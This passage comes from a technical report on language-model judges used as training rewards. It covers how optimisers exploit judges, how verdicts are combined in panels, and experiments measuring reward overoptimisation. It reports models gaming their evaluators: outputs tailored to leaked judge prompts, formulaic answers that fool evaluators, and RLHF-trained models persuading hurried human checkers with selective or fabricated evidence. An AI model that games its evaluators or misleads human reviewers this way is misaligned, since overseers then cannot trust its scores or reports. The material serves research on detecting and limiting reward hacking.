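The overstatement can't exceed 1 − a, where a is the system's accuracy. If a system is right 20% of the time, its accuracy can be overstated by up to 80 points, and the measured overstatement was 73.5. When Zhou let the same model reason in writing on a related set of problems, it started with 84% accuracy, and the overstatement after training was 8.6 points. The overstatement can therefore be largest on tasks that the system usually fails.

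### Can any automatic judge stay outside the system?

In *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, search researcher Laura Dietz argues that an automatic judge cannot remain independent for long because of what she calls a co-adaptation spiral. Researchers first find that a judge agrees with human assessors on existing systems. Developers then build the judge into new systems, for example to rerank search results or filter training data. These systems share the judge's signal, so its scores increasingly measure how closely a system follows the judge. The leaderboard still looks healthy, which encourages more developers to build the judge into their systems.

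In her example, researchers define the relevant documents as the top 20 results from BM25, an old keyword-ranking method. BM25 then gets a perfect score whether or not it is a good search method.

Dietz's central premise, stated most plainly in *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, her shorter account of the argument, is that whatever a developer can put into the evaluator can also go into the system. She applies this to panels, hidden labels, varied prompts and judges from different families, and concludes that only human judgement stays outside the system. She adds that a judge can distinguish systems only by qualities it can detect, so it may stop telling the best ones apart even if they share no components with it.

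Her argument doesn't imply that using a judge makes a system worse. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment*, describe a search entry that a team reranked with a language-model judge. Reranking moved the entry from seventh place to third under automatic assessment, and from ninth to fourth under human assessment.

In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) modified a system that searches documents and writes answers to tailor its answers to its judge. The system achieved near-perfect scores when parts of the evaluation, such as the judge's prompt or the list of facts a good answer should contain, had leaked or were predictable. Keeping a judge secret prevents leaks, but its preferences may still be predictable.

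Dietz's premise is too strong for a single training run. A developer could put the sealed judge into the reward, but if they follow the rules and leave it out, the optimiser can't train against it. This protection is incomplete because exploits can transfer between judges. GPT-4.1 wasn't part of the Llama model's reward, yet it preferred that model's outputs because they exploited a weakness it shared with the judges that were. Sealing a judge protects against errors that only it makes, but neither secrecy nor single use protects against errors it shares with the judges in the reward.

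Human judgement does not always stay outside training either, because reward models bring people's preferences into it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a model to answer questions about long passages, using a reward model trained on people's verdicts from an earlier study. New evaluators then had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. They didn't know which answers came from the trained model, and they earned more money for correct decisions. The share of answers they accepted rose by 6.0 percentage points after training, while the share that were correct barely changed. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, the share they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%.

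The new evaluators were in effect held-out judges, and the errors transferred to them. Some of the trained model's arguments relied on selective or fabricated evidence, which is hard to check in three minutes. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so the result is evidence against hurried human judgement in particular. The objection does not undermine Dietz's practical advice, which is to collect new human judgements on current systems in every evaluation cycle and to base the evaluation on material that a language model could not have produced from the question alone.

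### What can catch it

Reading a random sample of outputs takes less work than any other check, and it exposed the refusals in Liu and colleagues' experiment. If a trick appears in 5% of outputs, 60 randomly chosen outputs have a 95% chance of including at least one example of it. The sample should include outputs from both the start and the end of the run, so that the reader can see what changed.

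The reader also has to recognise the problem, which is harder when the answers look competent. In Zhou's study, the wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were tidy and, on average, shorter than those it had accepted before. Even careful readers may disagree. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026), people labelled models' written reasoning in tests of reward hacking. In two of the tests, agreement between annotators was only 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, though each test had just 15 items.

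A blind comparison by people is more systematic. Readers see two answers to the same prompt, one from the starting checkpoint and one from the final one, without knowing which is which. With 100 comparisons the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, small enough to tell an 80% win rate from an even split. Readers also shouldn't see the judge's verdict before giving their own. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* cites an experiment by Agudo and colleagues (2024) in which people who saw a system's assessment first usually agreed with it even when it was wrong. Hiding the verdict doesn't solve the problem that Wen and colleagues found, since their evaluators worked blind. Readers also need enough time, and often sources or tools, to check an answer's claims, so good comparisons are expensive.

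Ground-truth checks avoid opinion altogether. Even if most of a run's tasks have no answer key, the developer can include some that do and keep those answers out of the reward. Zhou used 128 such problems for many of his checks. At 20% accuracy, a sample that size has a margin of error of about 7 points, small enough to expose an overstatement of 74. (Known answers can also go into training, where even a few may help.)

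These checks cover only the tasks that have answers, and a system may solve those honestly while deceiving the judge on the rest. One of the deceptive Llama models scored 89.6% on creative writing but 39.1% on hard prompts, so a trick can work much better on some tasks than on others. The labelled sample also has to stay out of development. Wahi tuned a judge's instructions on 15 code repositories until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time, but agreement on the full set of 54 was 51.9%. If the 15 were part of the 54 and their results held, agreement on the other 39 was about 41%.

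A judge comes close to a ground-truth check when it works out its own answer before assessing the system's. In Zhou's tests, the judge accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers when it was only told to recompute the solution, but 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing. The judge must be able to solve the problems, however. On programming tasks, this procedure reduced the overstatement under an 8-billion-parameter judge from 38 points to 23, but increased it under a 1.7-billion-parameter judge from 59 to 64.

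Having the judge write its own answer first may also fail when there is no single right answer to compare against. Arena-Hard's instructions for hard prompts already require this, yet the Llama model trained with pairwise verdicts scored 86.2% on those prompts.

The rating curves can also contain warning signs, even when they agree. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, ratings rose steeply after hundreds of steps of slow improvement, probably when the models found a strategy that worked. An implausibly good result can be another warning sign, such as an 8-billion-parameter model outranking Gemini 2.5 at creative writing. In Wahi's six test suites, runs that found the answer files all scored 100%, while clean baselines ranged from 35.3% to 88.9%.

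A real improvement can also be sudden, so a jump is only a reason to read the outputs from before and after it. The absence of a jump is weak evidence that the judge isn't being exploited. In Wang's arithmetic runs, the models began to exploit their judges within the first few dozen steps, before any slow period that a jump could interrupt.

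## Combining several judges into one verdict

Held-out judges and spot checks can show that a run has gone wrong. A panel of judges acts earlier, because it changes the reward the optimiser receives. Its protection depends on the rule for combining verdicts and on how much the judges' errors differ.

### The rules on one example

Scores, unlike pairwise votes, need a common scale before they are combined. If one judge's scores for a set of answers have a standard deviation of 20 points and another's have 5, their plain mean mostly reflects the first judge's scores. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) subtract each judge's average from its scores and divide by their spread, calculating both from data not used in the search.

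Suppose judges A, B and C compare two candidates with frozen opponents rated 0. The first candidate contains an exploit that makes it slightly worse. B and C each prefer it in 45% of matches, but the exploit works on A, which prefers it in 90%. The second candidate is a real improvement. B and C each prefer it in 70% of matches, but A is biased against its style and prefers it in only 40%. The table gives each candidate's combined win rate, with its Elo rating in brackets, assuming the judges vote independently.

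| Rule | How it works | Exploit | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A alone | No panel | 0.90 (+382) | 0.40 (−70) |
| Mean | Average the win rates | 0.60 (+70) | 0.60 (+70) |
| Majority vote | The side with more votes wins the match | 0.648 (+106) | 0.658 (+114) |
| Unanimity | A win needs all three votes; split votes are draws | 0.576 (+53) | 0.571 (+50) |
| Median | Take the middle win rate | 0.45 (−35) | 0.70 (+147) |
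| Minimum | Take the lowest win rate | 0.45 (−35) | 0.40 (−70) |
| Mean minus a penalty | Subtract half the standard deviation of the three win rates | 0.494 (−4) | 0.529 (+20) |
| Covariance weights | Give more weight to judges with small, independent errors | 0.643 (+102) | 0.571 (+50) |

Every panel rule shrinks the exploit's 382-point lead, but the mean, majority vote, unanimity and covariance weights all leave it with a positive rating, so an optimiser would still keep it. The mean also gives the exploit and the improvement the same rating. (Drawing one of the three judges at random for each match would give the same 60% on average, for a third of the calls.)

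Majority voting favours the exploit more than the mean does because A almost always votes for it. The exploit then needs only one more vote, and at least one of B and C votes for it in 70% of matches. If B and C always voted alike, they would decide the majority, and the exploit would win only 45% of matches. Majority voting also works better than the mean when B and C clearly reject the exploit. If each preferred it in 20% of matches, it would win 33% by majority and 43% by the mean.

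Covariance weights minimise the variance of the combined error. If Σ is the table of variances and covariances of the judges' errors, the weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹1, where 1 is a column of ones. If judges A, B and C had equally large past errors, with a correlation of 0.5 between B's and C's and none between A's and either of the others', A gets a weight of 3/7 and B and C get 2/7 each. A gets more weight because its past errors were uncorrelated with the others', but this makes the panel more vulnerable when the optimiser finds an exploit that works on A.

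The median handles both candidates correctly because it ignores a single judge whose score is unusually high or low. But it needs enough matches to estimate a separate win rate from each of the three judges, since the median of three votes on one match is just the majority vote. It also fails if an exploit fools two of the three judges. *RoPoLL* (2026), which studies panels with faulty members, shows that no rule can recover the right score once faulty judges form a majority, unless it assumes something about how they fail. Judges can also fail without being exploited, as the smallest judge in that study did on 33% of the multilingual samples in one benchmark. If a program records an unreadable verdict as zero, the mean falls, but the median usually moves much less.

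The choice between mean and median can matter even without an exploit. *DLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal consultations, scores answers by the median of three judges. When two judges give 1 and the third gives 0, the median is 1 and the mean is 0.67. On the two criteria that required the most professional judgement, switching to the mean would have changed more than half of the scores by over 0.05.

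### What strict rules cost

The minimum stops the exploit, but it rates the real improvement even lower. An optimiser that uses the minimum would discard the improvement because one judge marks down its style. A judge that guesses also does damage, because one bad judge can in effect become the only judge. If A preferred the improvement in 50% of matches, the minimum would rate it at 0, and the optimiser would gain nothing by keeping it. A heavy penalty for disagreement has a similar drawback. In the example, subtracting a whole standard deviation lowers the exploit to −79 but also lowers the improvement to −29.

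Unanimity is more often used as a pass-or-fail rule, where an output passes only if every judge accepts it. Suppose each judge passes 95% of good outputs and 40% of bad ones. If their errors are independent, a panel of five that requires unanimity passes 77% of good outputs and 1% of bad ones. If the judges all make the same errors, the panel is no stricter than a single judge.

*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) measures this trade-off with three inexpensive judges on 1,000 proofs. Requiring unanimity raised precision (the share of accepted proofs that were correct) from 0.744 to 0.855, but lowered recall (the share of correct proofs that were accepted) from 0.912 to 0.777. The unanimous panel's rate of agreement with the reference verdicts was only 0.006 higher than that of its best member alone, well within the margin of error.

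*Vibe Coding on Trial* (Ullah and Serwadda, 2026) tested panels that accept a database query only if every judge accepts it, and checked the queries by running them. Every possible panel of one to six judges, drawn from six open models, assessed 492 queries written by the same six models. Some single judges accepted nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. The best pairs and trios did slightly better than the best single judge on the share of correct queries accepted minus the share of wrong ones accepted. Panels of four or five accepted few wrong queries but rejected many more correct ones. At every size, panels with weaker members tended to do worst. Five of the six models solved nearly all the tasks, so the figures for wrong queries rest on relatively few cases.

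Strict rules suit a final check, where a person can review rejected outputs. In a training loop, a wrongly rejected improvement is usually lost without anyone seeing it.

### The effective number of judges

Suppose J judges have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ between pairs. The sum of their errors has J variances of σ² and J(J − 1) covariances that average ρσ². Dividing by J² gives the variance of the mean error:

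Var(mean error) = σ² × (1 + (J − 1)ρ) / J

With fully independent judges, the variance would be σ² divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that would be as reliable as the panel:

effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

Leslie Kish used this formula for survey samples in 1965. With five judges and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is about 1.67. A sixth judge raises it only to 1.71, and adding more judges with the same correlation can't raise it above 1/ρ, which is 2 here. Halving the correlation to 0.25 would raise the five judges' effective number to 2.5.

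The effective number compares a panel with its average member, not its best. Suppose two judges have independent errors with variances of 1 and 9. Their effective number is 2, but their mean has an error variance of 2.5, so the better judge alone is more reliable. Averaging in a second judge helps only if its errors aren't much larger than the first judge's. The standard deviation of the second judge's errors can be up to 1.7 times as large if the two judges' errors are independent, but only 1.3 times if their correlation is 0.5.

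### What disagreement measures

Developers often treat disagreement within a panel as a warning and agreement as reassurance. Afrin and Shihab show why this can be wrong. Split each judge's error into a part m that all the judges share and a part u that is the judge's own, with all these parts independent. Measure disagreement as the average squared distance of the judges' scores from the panel mean. If the judges are equally strict on each prompt, then

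Var(mean error) = Var(m) + Var(u) / J

average disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1) / J

Disagreement between judges reflects only u, the part of their error that averaging reduces. The shared part, m, affects the panel's score in full. A panel can therefore disagree less than another and still be less accurate. Suppose five judges' errors each have a variance of 1. If the errors are independent, disagreement averages 0.8 and the mean error has a variance of 0.2. If half of the variance is shared, disagreement falls to 0.4 but the variance of the mean error rises to 0.6.

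Disagreement between judges can still help identify ambiguous prompts or outputs that one judge badly overrates. The penalty worked in the example because the exploit was an output of the second kind. It would not counter an exploit that raises every judge's score equally.

Analysing the scores alone cannot reveal an exploit that raises every judge's score by the same amount. Suppose we add an amount h to each answer's quality and subtract it from every judge's error, where h can differ between answers but averages zero over the candidates. Each score is the sum of quality and error, so the scores stay the same, and so do the disagreements between judges. For example, if three judges all score one answer two points above another, the first may be two points better, or the answers may be equally good and all three judges may overrate the first by two points. The scores fit both explanations,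 and adding a fourth judge with the same error would not change that. Telling them apart requires outside evidence or an assumption about how the errors arise.

### How far a search can inflate the panel's score

Afrin and Shihab also bound the damage that a search can do. Suppose the optimiser uses best of K on the panel's score. Let z be the panel's mean error on a candidate, measured apart from its offset for the prompt, and assume that large values of z are no more likely than under a normal distribution with variance v. For any positive number λ, the average of exp(λz) is then at most exp(λ²v/2). The largest of K such terms can't exceed their sum, so taking logarithms gives

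average of the largest z ≤ ln K / λ + λv / 2

The right-hand side is smallest when λ = √(2 ln K / v), which gives

average overstatement of the winner ≤ offset + √(2v ln K)

The offset cancels when candidates are compared, so the average quality lost relative to picking the best candidate is at most 2√(2v ln K). The table shows the first bound, without the offset, for judges whose errors each have variance 1. The last column shows how many candidates the optimiser could try before the bound reached 2.63, its value for one judge and 32 candidates.

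| Judges | v | Bound for K = 32 | Candidates for a bound of 2.63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 2.63 | 32 |
| Five, correlation 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.04 | About 320 |
| Five, independent | 0.2 | 1.18 | About 34 million |

The last column is 32 raised to the power of the effective number of judges, so independence matters a great deal in a long search. Five judges with a correlation of 0.5 allow only about ten times as many candidates as one judge.

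The figures are upper limits, and typical results are much lower. Afrin and Shihab simulated 120 combinations of panel size, correlation and K with normally distributed errors. The average overstatement was at most 56% of its bound, and the average loss of quality at most 12% of its bound.

An optimiser that learns from earlier verdicts can break the assumption behind the bound. The bound still holds for such an optimiser if, whatever has happened so far, the panel's error on the next candidate averages zero and is no more variable than before. Once the optimiser has found an exploit that the judges share, its next candidates will tend to contain that exploit, and the panel's average error on them will be above zero. Afrin and Shihab note that their guarantee can fail when a model trains against the panel.

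### Why one noisy reference looks like shared error

Measuring the judges' errors requires a reference for true quality, usually a gold judge, which makes errors of its own. If the reference underrates an answer by one point, every panel member's measured error on that answer rises by one point. When the reference's errors are independent of the judges' and have variance τ², they add τ² to every variance and covariance of the measured errors, exactly as an error shared by all the judges would.

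Suppose five judges and the reference all have independent errors with a variance of 1. When the judges' errors are measured against the reference, each has a variance of 2 and each pair has a covariance of 1, so the measured correlation is 0.5. The panel then appears equivalent to 1.67 independent judges, when it is equivalent to five. If the reference instead shares the panel's errors, the measurement misses them, and the panel can appear equivalent to more independent judges than it is.

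Two references can remove the first problem. The developer measures the judges' errors on each answer separately against each reference, then computes the covariance between the two sets of measurements. If the references' errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors, they don't contribute to this covariance, which then reflects only the judges' errors. This condition is most believable when the references work differently, as an answer key and a held-out judge do. Two related language models probably don't meet it.

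The method worked in Afrin and Shihab's simulations, but they couldn't confirm it on real judges. Two reference judges from different families ranked answers with a correlation of 0.42 on arithmetic problems, but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Afrin and Shihab also tried to use the method to set a guaranteed limit on a real panel's error. With 80 pairs of answers, the limit was too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a useful one would require about 100,000 pairs.

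### An audit of 31 panels

Afrin and Shihab compared the combination rules on five reward models from three families, which form 31 possible panels, counting single judges. SmolLM2, a very small language model with 360 million parameters, wrote 32 answers to each of 320 problems from the arithmetic set GSM8K. Afrin and Shihab used an answer key to identify the correct ones. They fitted the rules on some of the problems and tested them on 120 others.

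With all five judges and all 32 candidates, the plain mean picked a correct answer for 12 of the 120 test problems. The minimum, the penalty for disagreement and the covariance weights each picked 13 correct answers. CARE, a method that models hidden causes of shared error, picked 11, and the best single judge from the earlier data picked 9. None of these differences from the mean was statistically reliable.

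The rules differed more in how much they overstated the score of the answer they picked. The best single judge overstated it by 0.104 more than the mean of the five judges did (95% interval 0.067 to 0.144). Covariance weighting was the only alternative that didn't overstate it more than the mean. Compared with the average single judge, the mean picked correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often (interval 0.3 to 5.8) and overstated the score by 0.107 less.

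The audit is weak evidence that the rules are equally good. SmolLM2 got only 3% of its answers right, and 44 of the 120 test problems had any correct candidate. A rule that would help on a stronger system could easily look no better than the mean here. Still, the result means a developer needs a specific reason, such as a known faulty judge, to use something more complicated than the mean.

In an earlier test on other prompts, four of these reward models from three families were equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges. That test used a single learned judge as its reference, so noise in the reference may have made the panel look less independent than it was.

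### How independent real panels are

In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of replacing one large judge with several small ones from different developers. Their panel combined Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. It marked answers to factual questions by majority vote and scored chat answers by averaging the judges' scores. On three sets of factual questions, its agreement with people was 0.76, 0.91 and 0.87, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4 reached 0.63, 0.84 and 0.83, at seven to eight times the cost. On a harder set of questions, each judge in the panel was most generous to its own model's answers, and pooling the votes reduced this bias.

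The comparison with GPT-4 makes the panel look somewhat better than it is. Telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its agreement on the first set from 0.63 to 0.73. Haiku alone came within 0.014 of the panel on two sets and slightly beat it on the third.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how independent the judges in a larger panel are. He gave nine judges from seven model families three sets of 1,000 language-inference questions. In two sets, a judge had to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, it chose the likelier of two explanations. For each of these questions, the right answer was the majority view of 100 people. A fourth set came from RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two responses and the answer is already known. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, later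 tested 32 judges on the same three inference tasks.

| Task | Effective number, 9 judges | Effective number, 32 judges | Accuracy of the 9-judge majority | Accuracy of its best member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (inference) | 2.18 | 1.97 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI (inference) | 2.35 | 2.23 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI (explanations) | 2.48 | 2.00 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench (preferences) | 1.99 | not tested | 92.7% | 95.5% |

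On MNLI, independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote. The nine actual judges were wrong 9.1% of the time even when they all agreed, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Five judges provided 90% of the effective number of independent judges that the full panel of nine did. Having the judges reason before answering made their errors slightly more alike. Weighting the judges by accuracy barely helped. Weighting them by their error correlations raised accuracy on RewardBench to 94.1% but lowered it on AlphaNLI to 86.2%.

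Doubtful answer keys could explain some of this, because a wrong key makes all the judges look wrong together. But the effective number was only 2.67 on the MNLI questions where at least 80% of people agreed, and it was lowest on RewardBench, where the answers were settled. The best single judge is also a demanding comparison, since finding it requires known answers. And accuracy on fixed questions doesn't show whether the best judge or the panel is harder to exploit. Training runs against panels test that more directly.

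Li and colleagues warn that the effective number depends on what it measures. By one of their measures, the 32 judges estimated the spread of human opinion as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people would. Adding unlimited judges of the same kind would raise this only to between 2.4 and 4.0. A measure of how varied the judges' errors were gave higher figures, 4.2 to 6.5, but varied errors don't necessarily cancel in an average, so the lower figures are the relevant ones for a panel that averages its verdicts.

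### Why different families still err alike

Drawing judges from different model families, the usual way to make a panel more independent, did little in Kohli's panel. On MNLI, error correlations were about 0.44 for pairs from the same family and averaged 0.39 for pairs from different families. The most closely correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different families and had a correlation of 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of judges from 2.18 to 1.93.

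Strong models seem to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choice would give 33%. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, which would raise this figure even for unrelated models. But agreement was higher between models from the same company and, after allowing for that, between more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that agreement rose with accuracy across 130 models, comparing only models from different developers.

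These shared mistakes also affect judging. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted the wrong answers that both had chosen. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers and found that each gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5 72B passed 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the small Qwen model was right less often on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41% against 51%).

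Even adding a different kind of judge may not help much. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested two classifiers that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text. Ordinary language-model judges repeated 96% of the first classifier's most confident errors, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. For the second, the figures were 87% and 48%. The median verdict of a classifier and three language models never clearly beat the most accurate of the four.

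Choosing judges for a panel by their measured errors works better than choosing them by brand or accuracy alone. Li and colleagues began with the five or seven most accurate of their 32 judges and replaced at most two of them. In all eight cases, they found a panel that was 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate and whose errors were 25% to 56% more varied by their measure. The judges they removed ranked among the six most accurate, and the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. They compared thousands of panels on the same questions they used to measure accuracy, so some of the gain in accuracy is probably luck.

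A developer can measure a panel's independence on the labelled answers used to vet each judge. A few hundred should be enough, since Kohli's estimate settled after 200 to 300 questions. Answers from late in an earlier optimisation run are especially useful. Optimisation tends to eliminate tricks that only one judge rewards and keep those that work on all of them, so a panel may be less independent on later outputs than on early ones.

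## What happened when optimisers faced a panel

Researchers first optimised language models against panels of judges in 2023, using learned reward models, and have more recently used prompted language models.

### Five reward models with different seeds

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with a panel in place of the single training judge. The gold judge, a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on people's choices, labelled pairs of answers from a small language model. The panel consisted of five much smaller reward models trained on those labels, each with 44 million parameters in most experiments. The five saw the same data and differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the examples. In some experiments, Coste and colleagues reversed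 25% of the labels, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. They then optimised against the combined score using best of K, with K up to 12,500, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method older than GRPO.

In best of K, the panels' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than the average single reward model's with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones. These figures compare scores at the largest K, so they include any fall in a single reward model's gold score after its peak. The gold score never declined when panels used the minimum or the variance penalty, but it did decline with the mean when the labels were noisy.

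The decline was harder to prevent with PPO. Using the minimum or the variance penalty reduced it, but stopped it only when combined with a small penalty for distance from the starting model. A single reward model needed a distance penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final score. The mean did worse, probably because the language model was finding answers that only some of the five reward models overrated. With noisy labels, PPO on the mean multiplied the variance between the five scores by about 2.5, compared with a rise of only about 20% under the variance penalty.

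Adding a fourth member improved the results noticeably, and adding a fifth made little difference. The setup also favoured panels in one respect, because the gold judge both labelled the training data and defined quality. Any bias the reward models learned from the labels would therefore not appear as an error in the final check.

### Different pretraining

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested whether a panel's members should differ in more than their final stage of training. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, giving 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, continuing a conversation helpfully, and summarising news articles without contradicting them.

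On ordinary test data, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate. The largest ones averaged 71.4% on the Reddit task, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Their scores diverged when one of them picked the best of 64 summaries. The average score rose by 2.21 when measured by the model that did the picking, by 1.96 when measured by models with the same pretraining, and by 1.68 when measured by models with different pretraining. A held-out judge with the same pretraining would therefore have shown less than half of the gap shown by one with different pretraining.

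Eisenstein and colleagues explain that preference data don't fully determine a reward model. Many reward models can fit the data equally well but score unusual answers differently, and an optimiser moves towards unusual answers. A reward model's scores for those answers depend partly on what it happened to learn in pretraining, so reward models that share their pretraining share more of their errors.

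Panels of five reward models with different pretraining also worked better. A larger reward model preferred the best-of-64 summaries to ordinary ones 85.3% of the time when they were picked by a single reward model, 87.3% when picked by a panel that differed only in fine-tuning, and 90.0% when picked by a panel that differed in pretraining. Both panels used the mean of their members' scores. The mean was usually the best way to combine scores or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse.

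The next table gives the larger reward model's average score on the conversation task under reinforcement learning, for training judges with 220 million parameters. Both panels used the median. A smaller distance penalty lets the language model move further from its starting point.

| Distance penalty | Single reward model | Panel, different fine-tuning | Panel, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
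| 0.2 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.49 | 1.54 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.45 | 1.66 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.15 | 1.17 |

The score of the panel with different pretraining still fell, but it took more optimisation pressure and the drop was smaller. With 3-billion-parameter judges, the single reward model's score fell only at a penalty of 0.01, where both panels' scores were still rising.

The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the training judges, so Eisenstein and colleagues also used PaLM 2, a general-purpose language model, to compare the outputs. PaLM 2 also preferred the panels' results, but it detected more reward hacking in the reinforcement learning runs than the larger reward model did.

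Some failures affected every member of the panel. On the conversation task, about half of the trained model's answers were lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage they copied from the post. News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid contradicting the source. Disagreement within the panel did not reveal these failures, because reward models tend to disagree about borderline answers and can all be wrong in the same direction about answers unlike any in their training data.

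*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a general version of this result. The loss from independent errors in a panel of n reward models shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. But if the reward models share a bias, training converges on a model that is optimal for their biased average.

### Four families and a late collapse

The judges in Eisenstein and colleagues' panels shared an architecture and a set of preference data. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, used a panel drawn from four model families and checked the results against known answers.

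Researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on the arithmetic problems in GSM8K. An evaluator read each problem and solution, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes" when asked whether the answer was correct. When the model evaluated its own solutions, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost the same as when the reward was based on whether the answer was actually correct.

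Rentschler and Roberts then continued training long past that point. Accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic and disconnected from the problem. Many repeated the final answer over and over or simply asserted that it was the only logical conclusion.

To prevent this, they added three evaluators that did not change during training: Llama 3.2 3B, SmolLM3 3B and Mistral Nemo. The reward became the average of the four log-probabilities. It rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The model again found templates that most of the evaluators accepted.

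The combination rule makes this result more striking, because averaging logarithms gives extra weight to low probabilities. If three judges put the probability of "Yes" at 0.9 and the fourth puts it at 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.68, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to a probability of only 0.29. A single very low probability would therefore have greatly reduced the model's reward.

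The panel was fairly weak, though. One member was the model in training, and accuracy had already fallen when SmolLM3 was the only judge. The judges also gave verdicts without reasoning first. Better judges might have delayed the collapse, but the result shows that drawing judges from four families is not enough to prevent one.

### A few known answers

Rentschler and Roberts had more success when they showed the evaluator the correct answer for a small, random share of the training prompts before asking whether the solution was right. Accuracy stayed stable throughout the long training run when they did this for 10% of the prompts, and declined only slightly when they did it for 1%, or about one prompt in each batch of 96.

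They suggest that the known answers anchor how the evaluator judges correctness. The reward formula may also explain why so few known answers are enough. Suppose an empty phrase raises the probability of "Yes" from 0.90 to 0.99 on an ordinary prompt, which raises its logarithm by about 0.1. If a known answer lets the evaluator detect a wrong answer, the probability might be 0.001 instead of 0.99, which lowers the logarithm by 6.9. One detected mistake then cancels the gain from about 70 other prompts.

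Rentschler and Roberts subtract each group's average reward but, unlike standard GRPO, don't divide by the group's spread. Dividing would shrink the large reward differences on prompts with known answers, so making only 1% of prompts this kind might not be enough in a standard GRPO run. The model apparently served as its own evaluator in these runs, so they don't show how known answers and a panel work together. The runs also cover only one task, where every problem has a checkable answer, so the result might not carry over to a mixture of tasks.

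### Two judges and a rule for disagreement

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) report better results from a panel of prompted judges. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on medical and science questions, and each judge rated the answers against a rubric. When the ratings of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 were averaged, the trained model scored 30.7% on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, compared with 29.6% using Gemini alone and 33.8% using DeepSeek alone.

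The improvement came from dropping disputed answers. If the two ratings differ by more than a set share of the scale, the answer gets the average reward of the undisputed answers in its group, so the model learns nothing from it. The best panel paired DeepSeek with GPT-4o-mini. It dropped answers whose ratings differed by more than 30% of the scale and, for the rest, gave more weight to the more certain rating.

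GPT-4o-mini also graded the benchmark, so Liu, Harrington and colleagues had GLM-5.3-Flash, which played no part in training, regrade the same answers.

| Training judges | Graded by GPT-4o-mini | Graded by GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted, disputes dropped | 36.4% | 35.5% |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, mean, disputes dropped | 34.7% | 32.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.9% | 30.8% |
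| DeepSeek | 33.8% | 33.2% |
| Gemini | 29.6% | 28.5% |

Under the outside grader, the model trained with the best panel still scored 2.3 points higher than the model trained with the best single judge. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini alone lost 3.1 points when the grader changed, while the model trained with the panel that included GPT-4o-mini lost only 0.9, which suggests that the panel reduced overfitting to that judge. The model trained with the other panel lost its advantage under the outside grader, scoring one point lower than the model trained with DeepSeek alone.

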